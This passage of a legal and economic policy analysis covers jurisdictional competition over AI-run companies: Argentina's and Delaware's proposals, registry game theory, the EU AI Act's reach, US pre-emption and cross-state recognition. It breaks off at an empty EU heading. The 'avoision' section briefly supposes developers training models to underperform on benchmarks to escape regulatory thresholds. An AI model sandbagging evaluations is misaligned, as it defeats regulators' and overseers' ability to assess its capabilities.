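President Javier Milei's case for Argentina has three pillars, according to Jaureguy's *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (2026): a commitment to leave AI unregulated, a new legal category for non-human corporations, and a low corporate tax rate. Milei thinks that governments do not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it, and that early mistakes would hold back a technology as important as those of the industrial revolution. He also argues that nobody would invest in AI-run companies without limited liability, because AI systems that use their own judgement in unpredictable surroundings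 will sometimes cause losses. El Litoral's *Milei escribió en el Financial Times sobre una Inteligencia Artificial "sin regular"* (2026) reports that he compares the present to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company introduced limited liability.

The comparison is partly apt, because most investors in the Dutch company could not supervise a ship on the other side of the world, and the owner of an AI-run company may not be able to follow everything its agent does. But the Dutch company employed captains and merchants, whom courts could punish for their own crimes. If AI agents replace such people, limited liability removes more of the total deterrent than it did in 1602. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects more broadly that legal status for non-human corporations would leave the political and financial system without tools of control, as Perfil reported in *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió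 que Milei "creará un 'Estado IA' incontrolable"* (2026).

Milei does accept one important rule, that the non-human corporations would have to disclose who ultimately benefits from them, so that Argentina does not become a refuge for illicit money. If the authorities checked the disclosures, this would rule out the anonymous companies that worry LoPucki most.

### A game between two registries

A simple game makes the disagreement more precise. Two registries, A and B, each try to maximize their fee income by choosing strict or lenient rules for AI-run companies. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists A's income first and B's second.

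| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **A is lenient** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B is strict, A earns 6 by being strict and 9 by being lenient. If B is lenient, A earns 2 by being strict and 4 by being lenient. So A does better with lenient rules whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up lenient and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it captures Cary's worry. A promise to stay strict doesn't help, because each registry gains by breaking it.

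Now suppose that many clients value a credible registry because they need bank accounts and insurance, and banks distrust companies from a registry that doesn't vet them. If only one registry is lenient, it attracts fewer clients than before and earns 5 instead of 9.

| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| **A is lenient** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B is strict, A now does best by being strict too, since 6 is more than 5. But if B is lenient, A still does best by being lenient. It is now stable for both registries to be strict, and also for both to be lenient. This is an assurance problem, since each registry is willing to be strict if it is confident that the other will be.

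How confident must it be? Let p be the probability that B is strict. A expects to earn

strict: 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

lenient: 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p

A registry does better with strict rules only if p, the probability that its rival is strict, is above 2/3. A registry that thinks its rival is as likely as not to be strict will therefore choose leniency, even though it would prefer that both were strict. In this version, if each registry could inspect the other's files, or see how often the other turns applicants away, p might rise enough to keep both strict. In the first version, inspection alone would not keep either registry strict.

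For Winter and Romano to be right, clients would also have to value strict rules enough that a registry did well by being strict on its own. If the only strict registry earned 5 instead of 2, and the only lenient registry still earned 5, each would do better with strict rules whatever the other did. Competition would then raise standards without any agreement between them. Cary and Winter therefore disagree partly about an empirical question, which is what clients will pay for.

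Even with the original payoffs, two registries might stay strict if they compete year after year. Suppose that each registry stays strict until the other becomes lenient, and is then lenient for good. A registry that defects earns 9 once and 4 in every later year, while one that cooperates earns 6 every year. If a registry values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, cooperation is worth it when

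6/(1 − d) ≥ 9 + 4d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.6. Most governments that plan ahead would probably meet that condition. But retaliation works badly against newcomers. A small country with no registry business earns nothing now, so the threat of earning 4 a year would not put it off. If there are dozens of possible registries, it takes only one newcomer to upset the arrangement.

The payoffs also leave out everyone except the registries. If AI-run companies from lenient registries injure people in other countries, the registries' income doesn't fall, and the injured people can't vote in the registries' jurisdictions. Two registries could therefore settle on rules that suit them both but are bad for the world.

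Competition between jurisdictions will probably raise standards for some AI-run companies and lower them for others. A company that sells services to large businesses needs a good reputation, while one that wants to hide its owner will pay extra for a registry that lets it. The market could split, with some registries selling credibility and others secrecy. Both governments that have drafted laws so far have moved away from complete leniency. According to Lopez (2026), in *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms*, Argentina wants to be the first country to let AI run a company, but its bill requires a human guarantor, which Milei's original proposal did not. Delaware's draft includes capital and disclosure rules, though its liability shield is generous. Neither government has had to compete for a client yet, so the pressure to relax the rules may come later.

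### Whether the activity would move offshore

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure "beyond the reach of any court" if the United States does not offer it an accountable home. Their argument combines three claims: that AI-run businesses will exist anyway, that they will leave, and that a domestic charter would bring them back.

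AI systems can almost certainly run some kinds of business. An AI agent already makes most of the decisions at a shop in San Francisco, and ordinary LLCs can delegate a great deal to software. But these businesses operate under ordinary liability rules. Delaware's draft would add a stronger liability shield, and the existence of AI-run businesses without it is no evidence that they need it.

The second claim is harder to assess. Registering abroad is cheap, but a firm has little reason to do it if it can already do what it wants at home. The closest precedent is decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are also digital and often founded by people who distrust governments. LoPucki expected states to compete for DAOs by relaxing their rules. Blaszczyk, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* (2024), replies that the ordinary LLC was already about as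 permissive as company law can be, so states had little left to relax. Several prominent projects registered as plain Delaware LLCs. The Dash project used foreign law without abandoning American law, combining a Delaware corporation with a New Zealand trust.

Some DAO founders avoided registering anywhere, hoping that no state could enforce its law against them. This is the best evidence for the offshore argument, but it also shows that courts can rule against such organisations. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued one of them, Ooki DAO, alleging that its founders had expected the structure to protect them from regulators. In 2023 a federal court in California gave the commission a default judgment because nobody defended the case. Collecting the money can be difficult. Even so, the case and a private class action in California both relied on the theory that holders of a DAO's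 voting tokens are partners, each liable for all of its debts. That is a strong reason to register somewhere, and an American LLC is usually enough.

The record on the third claim is discouraging. Wyoming created its special form for DAOs in 2021, and several hundred registered in the next few years. One database listed more than 19,000 DAOs in October 2023, so Wyoming had attracted a few per cent of them at most. The statute imposed more requirements than ordinary LLC law and offered few benefits in return. For example, a Wyoming DAO must publish an identifier for the smart contracts that run it, and the law dissolves it if it takes no action for a year or if no human controls it. Some practitioners advised DAOs to avoid such laws. Blaszczyk notes that nobody had yet properly measured the laws' effects.

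Delaware's draft offers more in return because its shield is valuable. It could therefore attract many more firms than Wyoming did, but not necessarily those that would have gone offshore. An applicant must reveal its owner and submit to a committee, which a firm that wants to stay anonymous will not do. LoPucki argues that algorithms have their greatest advantage over human managers in crime, and criminal businesses would be the least likely to apply.

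Suppose 100 AI-run businesses would start regardless of what Delaware does, and without the new charter 30 would register offshore and 70 would be ordinary American companies. The charter attracts 10 of the 30 and 20 of the 70. The offshore argument is only about the 10, which are now supervised, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want. The 20 are supervised too, but their owners escape claims they might otherwise have had to pay. Whether Delaware has made the public safer depends on how good the supervision is and how careful the owners of the 20 become once they have less to lose.

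The argument that strict rules will drive firms elsewhere has no natural stopping point. If Delaware sets a high capital requirement, a firm can threaten to move to Argentina. If Argentina requires a human guarantor with substantial assets, the firm can make the same threat about the Marshall Islands. Each government can then justify a lower standard by pointing to the next jurisdiction, which is how Cary thought the race worked. An official who uses this argument should be able to say which safeguards the state would keep even if some firms left because of them.

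The people who make the offshore argument have something to gain from it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in Delaware's scheme, and Milei wrote his article, with help from Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, to attract AI firms. On the other side, Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give no figures for how many businesses have left or would leave, so a legislator should treat the offshore argument as a plausible forecast by an interested party.

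Argentina has more to gain from data centres than from registrations, because a data centre brings construction work and can't easily leave, while a registered company may bring only a fee. A separate bill, which the government sent to Congress before Milei's article appeared, offers tax breaks and favourable currency rules mainly to firms that build large data centres. It does not mention non-human corporations, according to Jaureguy. If Argentina uses lenient company law mainly to advertise itself to data-centre investors, it might keep the law lenient even if few AI-run companies register.

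### Four ways the competition could end

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and firms. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, firms comply or evade. The government can tolerate evasion or toughen enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Firms may then leave the market. The game can end with no regulation, firms complying and adapting their products, partial evasion, or withdrawal, as when Google and Meta stayed out of China rather than accept its censorship.

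When many countries play at once, each also has to consider what the others offer. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results.

| Outcome | What governments do | What firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Regulate at home and accept some arbitrage | Operate across borders under varying rules |
| International harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Support agreement if differing rules cost them a lot |
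| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | One large jurisdiction regulates early and strictly | Apply its standard worldwide |
| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own regimes whatever the cost | Make separate products or leave some markets |

Costs strongly affect whether jurisdictions' rules converge and whether firms apply one jurisdiction's rules elsewhere. Competition authorities made their merger rules more alike because a single country could block a large international merger, which was very expensive for the firms involved. Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, since making two versions would have cost more. AI firms have been less willing to follow the EU, and Meta and Apple delayed some AI products there. China accepts the cost of separate systems because it regards control over AI as a matter of national security.

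*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) forecasts "strategic fragmentation" for AI as a whole. Countries will insist on their own rules where they see a national interest, as with computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where the benefits are clear. The article considers both global harmonisation and a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. Governments risk arbitrage if they let rules differ, and fragmentation if they shut out foreign systems to prevent it. Clubs of countries with similar interests may partly resolve this trade-off.

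Most AI regulation applies wherever a product is sold, so a firm that sells in fifty countries has to follow fifty sets of rules, but it needs a charter from only one of them. If that country's charter law is lenient and the others recognise its companies, strict charter laws elsewhere have little effect. Multiple local regimes therefore seem the most likely outcome for AI-run companies, with more arbitrage than such regimes would allow for products. Fragmentation would require host countries to refuse to recognise foreign AI-run companies, which they rarely do with ordinary ones.

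Lancieri and colleagues worry most about firms harmonising rules themselves, by persuading one government after another to adopt the light rules they prefer. Company law is especially open to this because states often copy each other's successful forms. Tennessee's DAO statute, for example, is almost identical to Wyoming's. If Delaware adopts the AIC and it makes money, other states may copy the whole design, including the liability shield and the minimum capital that Delaware's Secretary of State has chosen.

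## Whether large markets can enforce their rules on foreign AI

Some people think the threat of relocation is overstated because a firm can't take its customers with it. A company that moves to Argentina must still follow European rules while it sells AI to Europeans. Lenient jurisdictions might attract registrations, but they could not weaken the rules that protect users elsewhere.

This view is largely right about firms that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it, but much less convincing for models that anyone can download.

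### When a rule spreads beyond its own market

The law professor Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect in 2012, gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers rather than capital. The product must also be hard to divide, so that following the strict rule everywhere costs less than making a separate version for each market.

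The first four conditions largely determine whether the EU can enforce its rules at home, and the fifth largely determines whether those rules spread abroad. Lancieri's forecast that AI rules will not soon have a Brussels effect could therefore be correct even if no firm escapes the EU's rules inside the EU.

The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so its market is large enough to matter. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. A firm that makes a 20% profit on its European sales would need €2 million of sales to cover €400,000. A large developer would hardly notice the cost, but a start-up with a handful of European customers might reasonably leave the market.

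It is less clear whether the EU has the capacity and political will to enforce its AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for the worst violations, and the European Commission has an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. But in 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply were not ready.

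For AI, a rule can meet one of Bradford's last two conditions but not the other. A deployment rule, such as a duty to label AI-generated images, applies based on where users are, so a firm can't avoid it by moving while it still serves them. But the firm can label images only for Europeans, so the rule may have no effect abroad.

If an EU rule on training covers only training inside the EU, a developer can avoid it by training elsewhere. If the EU instead makes the rule a condition of sale, it also applies to models trained elsewhere. Large models cost so much to train that few developers would make a second one for Europe, so most would have to follow the rule for the one model they sell everywhere.

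The AI Act tries to apply EU copyright rules to foreign developers by requiring anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Yew and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether that law covers machine learning outside the EU. If it doesn't, a developer could train a model abroad on works it could not lawfully have copied in the EU, then sell the model in the EU with a valid policy.

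### What the AI Act covers, and from when

Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers foreign providers who sell in the EU, deployers located there (people and organisations that use an AI system professionally), importers and distributors. The provision on output that "is used in the Union" reaches furthest.

Suppose a Brazilian firm ranks job applicants for a Brazilian client, and the client forwards the ranking to its office in Lisbon. The firm has sold nothing in Europe, but on the wording of Article 2, the Act applies to it because the ranking is used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, refers instead to output "intended to be used" in the EU. On that reading, the Act doesn't apply to the firm if it didn't know the ranking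 would go to Lisbon. This is fairer to the firm, which can hardly prepare for rules it doesn't know apply, but it also rewards firms for not asking where their output goes.

The provision on output mentions only AI systems. For a general-purpose model, the test is whether the developer placed it on the EU market, so a developer that excludes Europe in its licence has a better chance of staying outside the Act.

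The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act's timetable, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the new dates that fall in December 2026. The Act's original dates for general-purpose models still apply.

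| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the duty to mark synthetic content for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
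| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products |

The amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the most expensive duties won't take effect for at least a year, so nobody can yet know how many firms will leave Europe because of them.

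### South Korea, California and New York

A regulator needs someone to send its orders to before it can enforce a rule against a foreign firm. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, therefore requires large foreign AI firms with no office in the country, such as those with a million daily users there, to appoint a local representative. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too little to matter to a firm of that size. The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for foreign providers of high-risk systems and for many foreign providers of general-purpose models. A representative makes it easier to start a case, but the regulator's power still comes mainly from the firm's wish to keep its customers.

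California and New York have no such requirement in their frontier-model laws, which use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers above both thresholds must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law applies to models developed or used in the state, while California's defines a developer by the computing power it uses, regardless of its location. Reincorporating in Nevada would therefore not exempt a firm from either law.

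States also regulate particular uses of AI. Minnesota has banned AI "nudification", which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. A federal court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, and the court has not yet decided whether the ban violates free speech. Moving its headquarters would not have helped xAI avoid the ban, which may be why it went to court.

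### Federal attempts to displace state laws

A firm that can't escape a state's rule by moving can hope for federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress had passed no statute pre-empting state AI laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to weaken those laws by other means.

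An executive order of December 2025 told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. One ground for the challenges, according to the Justice Department memo that created the task force, is that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no power to eliminate state laws, and EPIC has said the same of the commission. Butler is surely right about the president, because an executive order can't repeal a statute.

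Such pressure can work without a legal victory. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law in April 2026, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on giving people notice. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found other states regulating AI more and more often six months after the president's warning.

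US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill would have left existing state frontier laws in place, but a critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

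Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users and protect children. In November Trahan proposed turning this into a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes that version more likely to pass there. The Senate may prefer something else. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

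A federal minimum would stop states from attracting developers with weaker rules, though somebody would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. A federal maximum would free developers in every state from stricter state rules, which they could otherwise avoid only by giving up customers.

### How seriously to take threats to leave

AI companies have often warned that strict rules will drive them or their investment away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects several other warnings. OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly based on how clear the rules are and how easy they are to comply with, and that investment and talent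 will follow. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Anthropic warned that a shortage of energy, rather than safety rules, might force American developers to relocate overseas.

Abiri answers that regulation is less of a burden than the companies suggest, and can even help them. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox that cut the average time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed its tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also cites Bradford's argument that Europe's technology firms lag mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. A firm that leaves for China will also face strict rules. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators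 completed a security assessment.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because firms that finish a sandbox were probably already better than average, and the sandbox may explain only part of their investment. The article also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Most of its evidence is about whether rules slow innovation, and little of it is about how many AI firms have moved.

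Still, the industry's warnings don't show that firms can escape deployment rules by relocating. OpenAI's submission is about where to train models, which developers can choose. A founder who moves a headquarters from London to Dubai still has to follow British rules when selling to British customers. A threat to relocate is more credible when a government wants the investment itself, such as a data centre or a laboratory, than when it only wants to protect local users.

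### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Several large firms have held AI products back from the EU. The best-known cases from 2023 to 2025 ended as follows.

| Product | What happened | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched widely in May 2023, but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions | Complied after a delay |
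| Meta AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, then launched in the EU in March 2025 with fewer features | Complied with a reduced product |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Withheld in 2024 through a licence that excludes people and companies based in the EU | Withheld the models but kept its other products there |
| Apple Intelligence | Delayed in June 2024 and launched on European iPhones in April 2025 | Launched after a delay |

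None of the three companies escaped a European rule by moving, and none left the European market entirely. The usual result was a delay, in which the company lost some revenue and Europeans waited some months for access. In these cases, the EU's market power was enough to make companies comply or stay out.

The AI Act was not the main reason for any of the delays. Google and Meta were dealing mainly with data protection law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The table also leaves out small firms that decided never to offer a product in Europe, because such decisions rarely make the news. A company that delays a product may also partly want to show lawmakers the drawbacks of their rules, so its explanation may be incomplete.

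### Avoiding the Act without leaving

Firms can avoid the AI Act in many ways without relocating. Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They sort it into three tiers, depending on whether a firm tries to fall outside the Act, qualify for an exemption or get into a category with lighter duties.

A firm could keep its AI system outside the EU and have people there read the output and make the final decision about a European customer. It could then argue that only a human decision, and no AI output, reached Europe. It could make a similar argument if it passed the output through ordinary software first. A firm might also add a human reviewer and claim that the system is no longer autonomous, but this argument seems weak because the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems that produce recommendations.

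The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a firm might label commercial work as research and later use the results in products. The Act also has exemptions for open-source AI, but they don't cover high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models. To claim these exemptions, a firm could release a model under a nominally open licence while withholding what others would need to use it.

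Developers could try to avoid stricter rules by changing how their AI systems are categorized. A model normally counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer could train a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one that is nearly as good but stays below the limit. The developer could also choose benchmarks that make the model look less capable, or train the model to underperform on them. A company selling an educational tool, which would often be classified as high-risk, might present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

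Most of these tactics are hypothetical, and Yew and colleagues say there was little documentation of firms using them. Some have failed elsewhere. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

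Only some of the tactics depend on geography. The EU could block many of the tactics by clarifying its definitions or requiring independent risk assessments, as the paper recommends. A firm that wants lighter obligations may find it cheaper to relabel its product than to move, so regulators should probably worry more about relabeling.

### Models that anyone can download

The enforcement methods described so far all assume that a supplier controls the product. If OpenAI breaks a European rule, the EU can order the company to change or withdraw its service, and fine it if it refuses. The order works because the model runs on servers that OpenAI owns or rents, and European users must connect to them.

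A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up control of the model, because anyone can copy the file and run it on their own hardware. If a regulator later finds the model dangerous, the developer can stop distributing it and release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies or make anyone update them. It usually can't see who is using them either. A fine may also be hard to collect if the developer has no office or sales in the country. A developer that gives its models away may earn less than the $500 million a year that triggers the heavier duties in California and New York.

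Meta's licence for its image-reading models denies Europeans the right to use the models directly, but lets them use products that other companies build with them. Nothing in the model files stops someone in Paris from running a copy.

Chinese models are now a test of what a government can do about foreign AI. Those with downloadable weights are cheap and easy to customise, and American companies such as Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use them.

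The US government could bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It could enforce these restrictions against American users without the cooperation of any Chinese laboratory. The EU can do something similar, because the AI Act covers deployers in the EU wherever their models come from. The US and the EU could also put duties on cloud companies and on websites that host the model files.

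Applying rules to the users of an AI model works fairly well when those users are businesses with a name and assets to lose. It also requires regulators to supervise thousands of users instead of a few developers, and many of those users know little about how the model was trained or tested. Such rules are difficult to enforce at all against individuals who run a model on their own computers or criminals who use one from abroad.

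## Whether an AI-run company chartered in one place must be recognised in another

A state that dislikes AI-run companies could refuse to treat a foreign one as a company, and a charter from Delaware or the Marshall Islands would then be of little use there. This is because a company needs courts that let it sue, registries that record its property, and customers who can rely on its contracts, whereas anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a downloaded model without a government's help.

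States rarely refuse to recognise an ordinary company chartered elsewhere, and they would probably rarely refuse an AI-run one. Courts in the United States and the EU usually accept that a company formed elsewhere exists. States may have more freedom to reject a company's AI manager, require a local licence or apply their own law to its contracts.

### The internal affairs rule

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, wherever it is headquartered. Internal affairs are the relations among the company, its officers, directors and shareholders, such as how shareholders elect the board. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the rule to the 1860s, when most companies operated only in the state that chartered them.

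The rule survived the railway era partly because no state wanted to lose business by abandoning it first. It is also simpler for companies, since one with shareholders in fifty states would struggle to follow fifty different rules on electing its board. Every state now follows some version of the rule, and 67% of Fortune 500 companies have a Delaware charter, so a state that turned Delaware companies away would badly harm itself.

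The rule has weakened over time. It once covered a company's internal affairs broadly, but laws protecting employees and creditors now mostly fall outside it. Courts also used to treat it as a reason not to hear a case, but now treat it as a presumption about which law to apply.

Lipton (2023), in *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, argues that the two usual justifications for the doctrine conflict. The first is that a company is the creation of its chartering state, so no other state can alter its internal structure. The second is that a company is a contract between investors and managers. Another state could then override its terms if it had a materially greater interest in the matter, as it can with other contracts. If Delaware lets an AI agent manage a company, Utah could not override that arrangement under the first justification but might be able to under the second.

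Lipton wants courts to weigh the interests of the states involved. In *Internal Affairs Revisited*, Sterk (2026) argues that they should normally defer to the chartering state, but consider another state's law if a company incorporated abroad or does all its business in one other state. The first exception would cover a Marshall Islands company run by AI, and the second would cover a Delaware one that operated only in Utah. However, Sterk is concerned with protecting shareholders, and the single owner of a Delaware AIC chose Delaware's law. Utah would most want to protect customers and strangers.

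The result can depend on which court hears the case. An investor hoped to block a merger under a California statute that applies some of the state's company law to companies chartered elsewhere if most of their business and shareholders are in California. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court applied only Delaware law because the company had a Delaware charter, and the investor lost. A California court might have decided differently.

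### What the US Constitution requires

The Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect the laws and court judgments of the others, but the Supreme Court applies it much more strictly to judgments. A state with significant connections to a dispute may apply its own statute instead of another state's. But a state must enforce another state's final judgment, even if the judgment offends its own policy, as long as the first court had jurisdiction. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), Mississippi had to enforce a Missouri judgment on a cotton-futures deal, although the parties had made the deal in Mississippi, where it was illegal gambling.

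A Delaware statute on AICs would therefore bind Utah much less than a Delaware judgment in favour of an AIC. Utah would probably still let the company do business there. States normally register an out-of-state company once it files a form, pays a fee and names a local agent to receive legal papers. A company that only sells across state lines often doesn't have to register.

The dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine, also limits how far a state can obstruct interstate commerce. A ban on only outside companies with AI managers would probably fail, because it would discriminate against other states. A ban that also covered local companies would have a better chance. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.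 *Dormancy and Delaware* argues that the decision leaves the internal affairs rule with less protection. The Supreme Court has never held that the Constitution requires the rule.

### A Delaware AIC sells services in Utah

Suppose Delaware enacts its draft, and an AIC that does bookkeeping agrees to a $40,000 contract with a dental practice in Salt Lake City. The practice is a company, since the draft seems to bar AICs from dealing with individuals.

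Utah would almost certainly accept that the AIC exists. In AGORA's copy, Utah's ban forbids courts to recognise legal personhood in AI, but it does not list companies. Its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a committee, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* points out that corporations kept their personhood. A court could treat the AIC like any other Delaware company without ruling on the status of the software.

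Whether another state must recognise the company's AI manager is a harder question. The Delaware General Assembly's draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to a manager, and makes the operating agreement binding on the agent. Utah's ban covers obligations as well as rights, so the dental practice could argue that a court would be recognising legal personhood in an AI system if it accepted the agent as manager.

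A Utah court could probably avoid the question. Disputes about who manages an AIC are mostly between the company and its owner, and would normally go to a Delaware court. In a dispute over an unpaid bill, the Utah court could treat the software as the company's tool. Utah and nearly every other state have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed.

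Recognising a company does not give it permission to do regulated work. If the AIC wanted to audit the practice's accounts, it would need a Utah licence, and accountancy licences depend on having qualified humans. Delaware's sandbox grants exemptions only from Delaware's rules. The draft describes the sandbox as giving access to "the market in this State", but lets the committee that runs it make agreements with other regulators so that participants can operate elsewhere. Utah's AI office, which can already relax the state's rules for pilots, might be willing to make such an agreement.

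**Its contracts.** The draft's governing-law clause applies Delaware law to four matters:

- the AIC's internal affairs;
- the owner's liability for the AIC's debts;
- the AIC's contracts, unless a contract provides otherwise;
- the AIC's liability for torts (wrongful harms), unless choice-of-law principles require otherwise.

The provisions on internal affairs and the owner's liability follow ordinary company law. The provision on contracts goes further, because courts don't usually apply a state's law to a contract merely because the seller is incorporated there. A Utah court would use its own choice-of-law rules to decide which law governs a contract to do bookkeeping for a Salt Lake City dentist.

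The draft's rule that disputes go only to Delaware's Court of Chancery could matter more. If the practice doesn't pay, the AIC's owner can sue there in the company's name. The AI agent can't, because only the owner may start a lawsuit for the AIC. If the owner wins, Utah must enforce the judgment, whatever its courts think of AI managers. The practice's best defence would be that it never really consented to this rule, so the Delaware court had no jurisdiction. If it argued this in Delaware and lost, it could not raise the argument again in Utah.

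### The same company in a state that bans AI managers

Utah's ban doesn't mention managers, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would ban AI managers in "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and void any such appointment. The bill was still in committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives, and will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it passes. The *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, a Missouri House bill, contains a similar ban.

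Suppose a state enacts Ohio's wording and the AIC takes on a customer there. The bill has no clause on companies from other states. A judge who wanted to respect the internal affairs rule could read "any" entity as any entity formed in the state, since the choice of manager is a central internal affair. A judge who read "any" literally would apply the ban to the AIC, which would then have a valid manager in Delaware but not in the customer's state.

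The contract might still be binding, because a company can be bound by a promise it allowed someone to make in its name, even if that person's appointment was defective. If a void appointment made every contract void, the ban would mainly hurt local customers, who could no longer hold the AIC to its promises. The AIC would face more risk if it had to sue a customer for payment in a local court.

Another clause of the bill, which could cause more trouble, attributes assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. If that person is the AIC, nothing changes. If it is the AIC's owner, the company's assets would count as the owner's, which would undermine the separation between company and owner that makes the AIC attractive.

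The owner could avoid most of this cheaply by setting up an ordinary local company with a human manager. That company would sign the contracts and hire the AIC to do the work, and its manager could follow the AI agent's advice every time. A state that wanted to stop this would have to regulate how much control software has over a company's decisions, which is much harder to check than a manager's name.

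### Recognition in the EU

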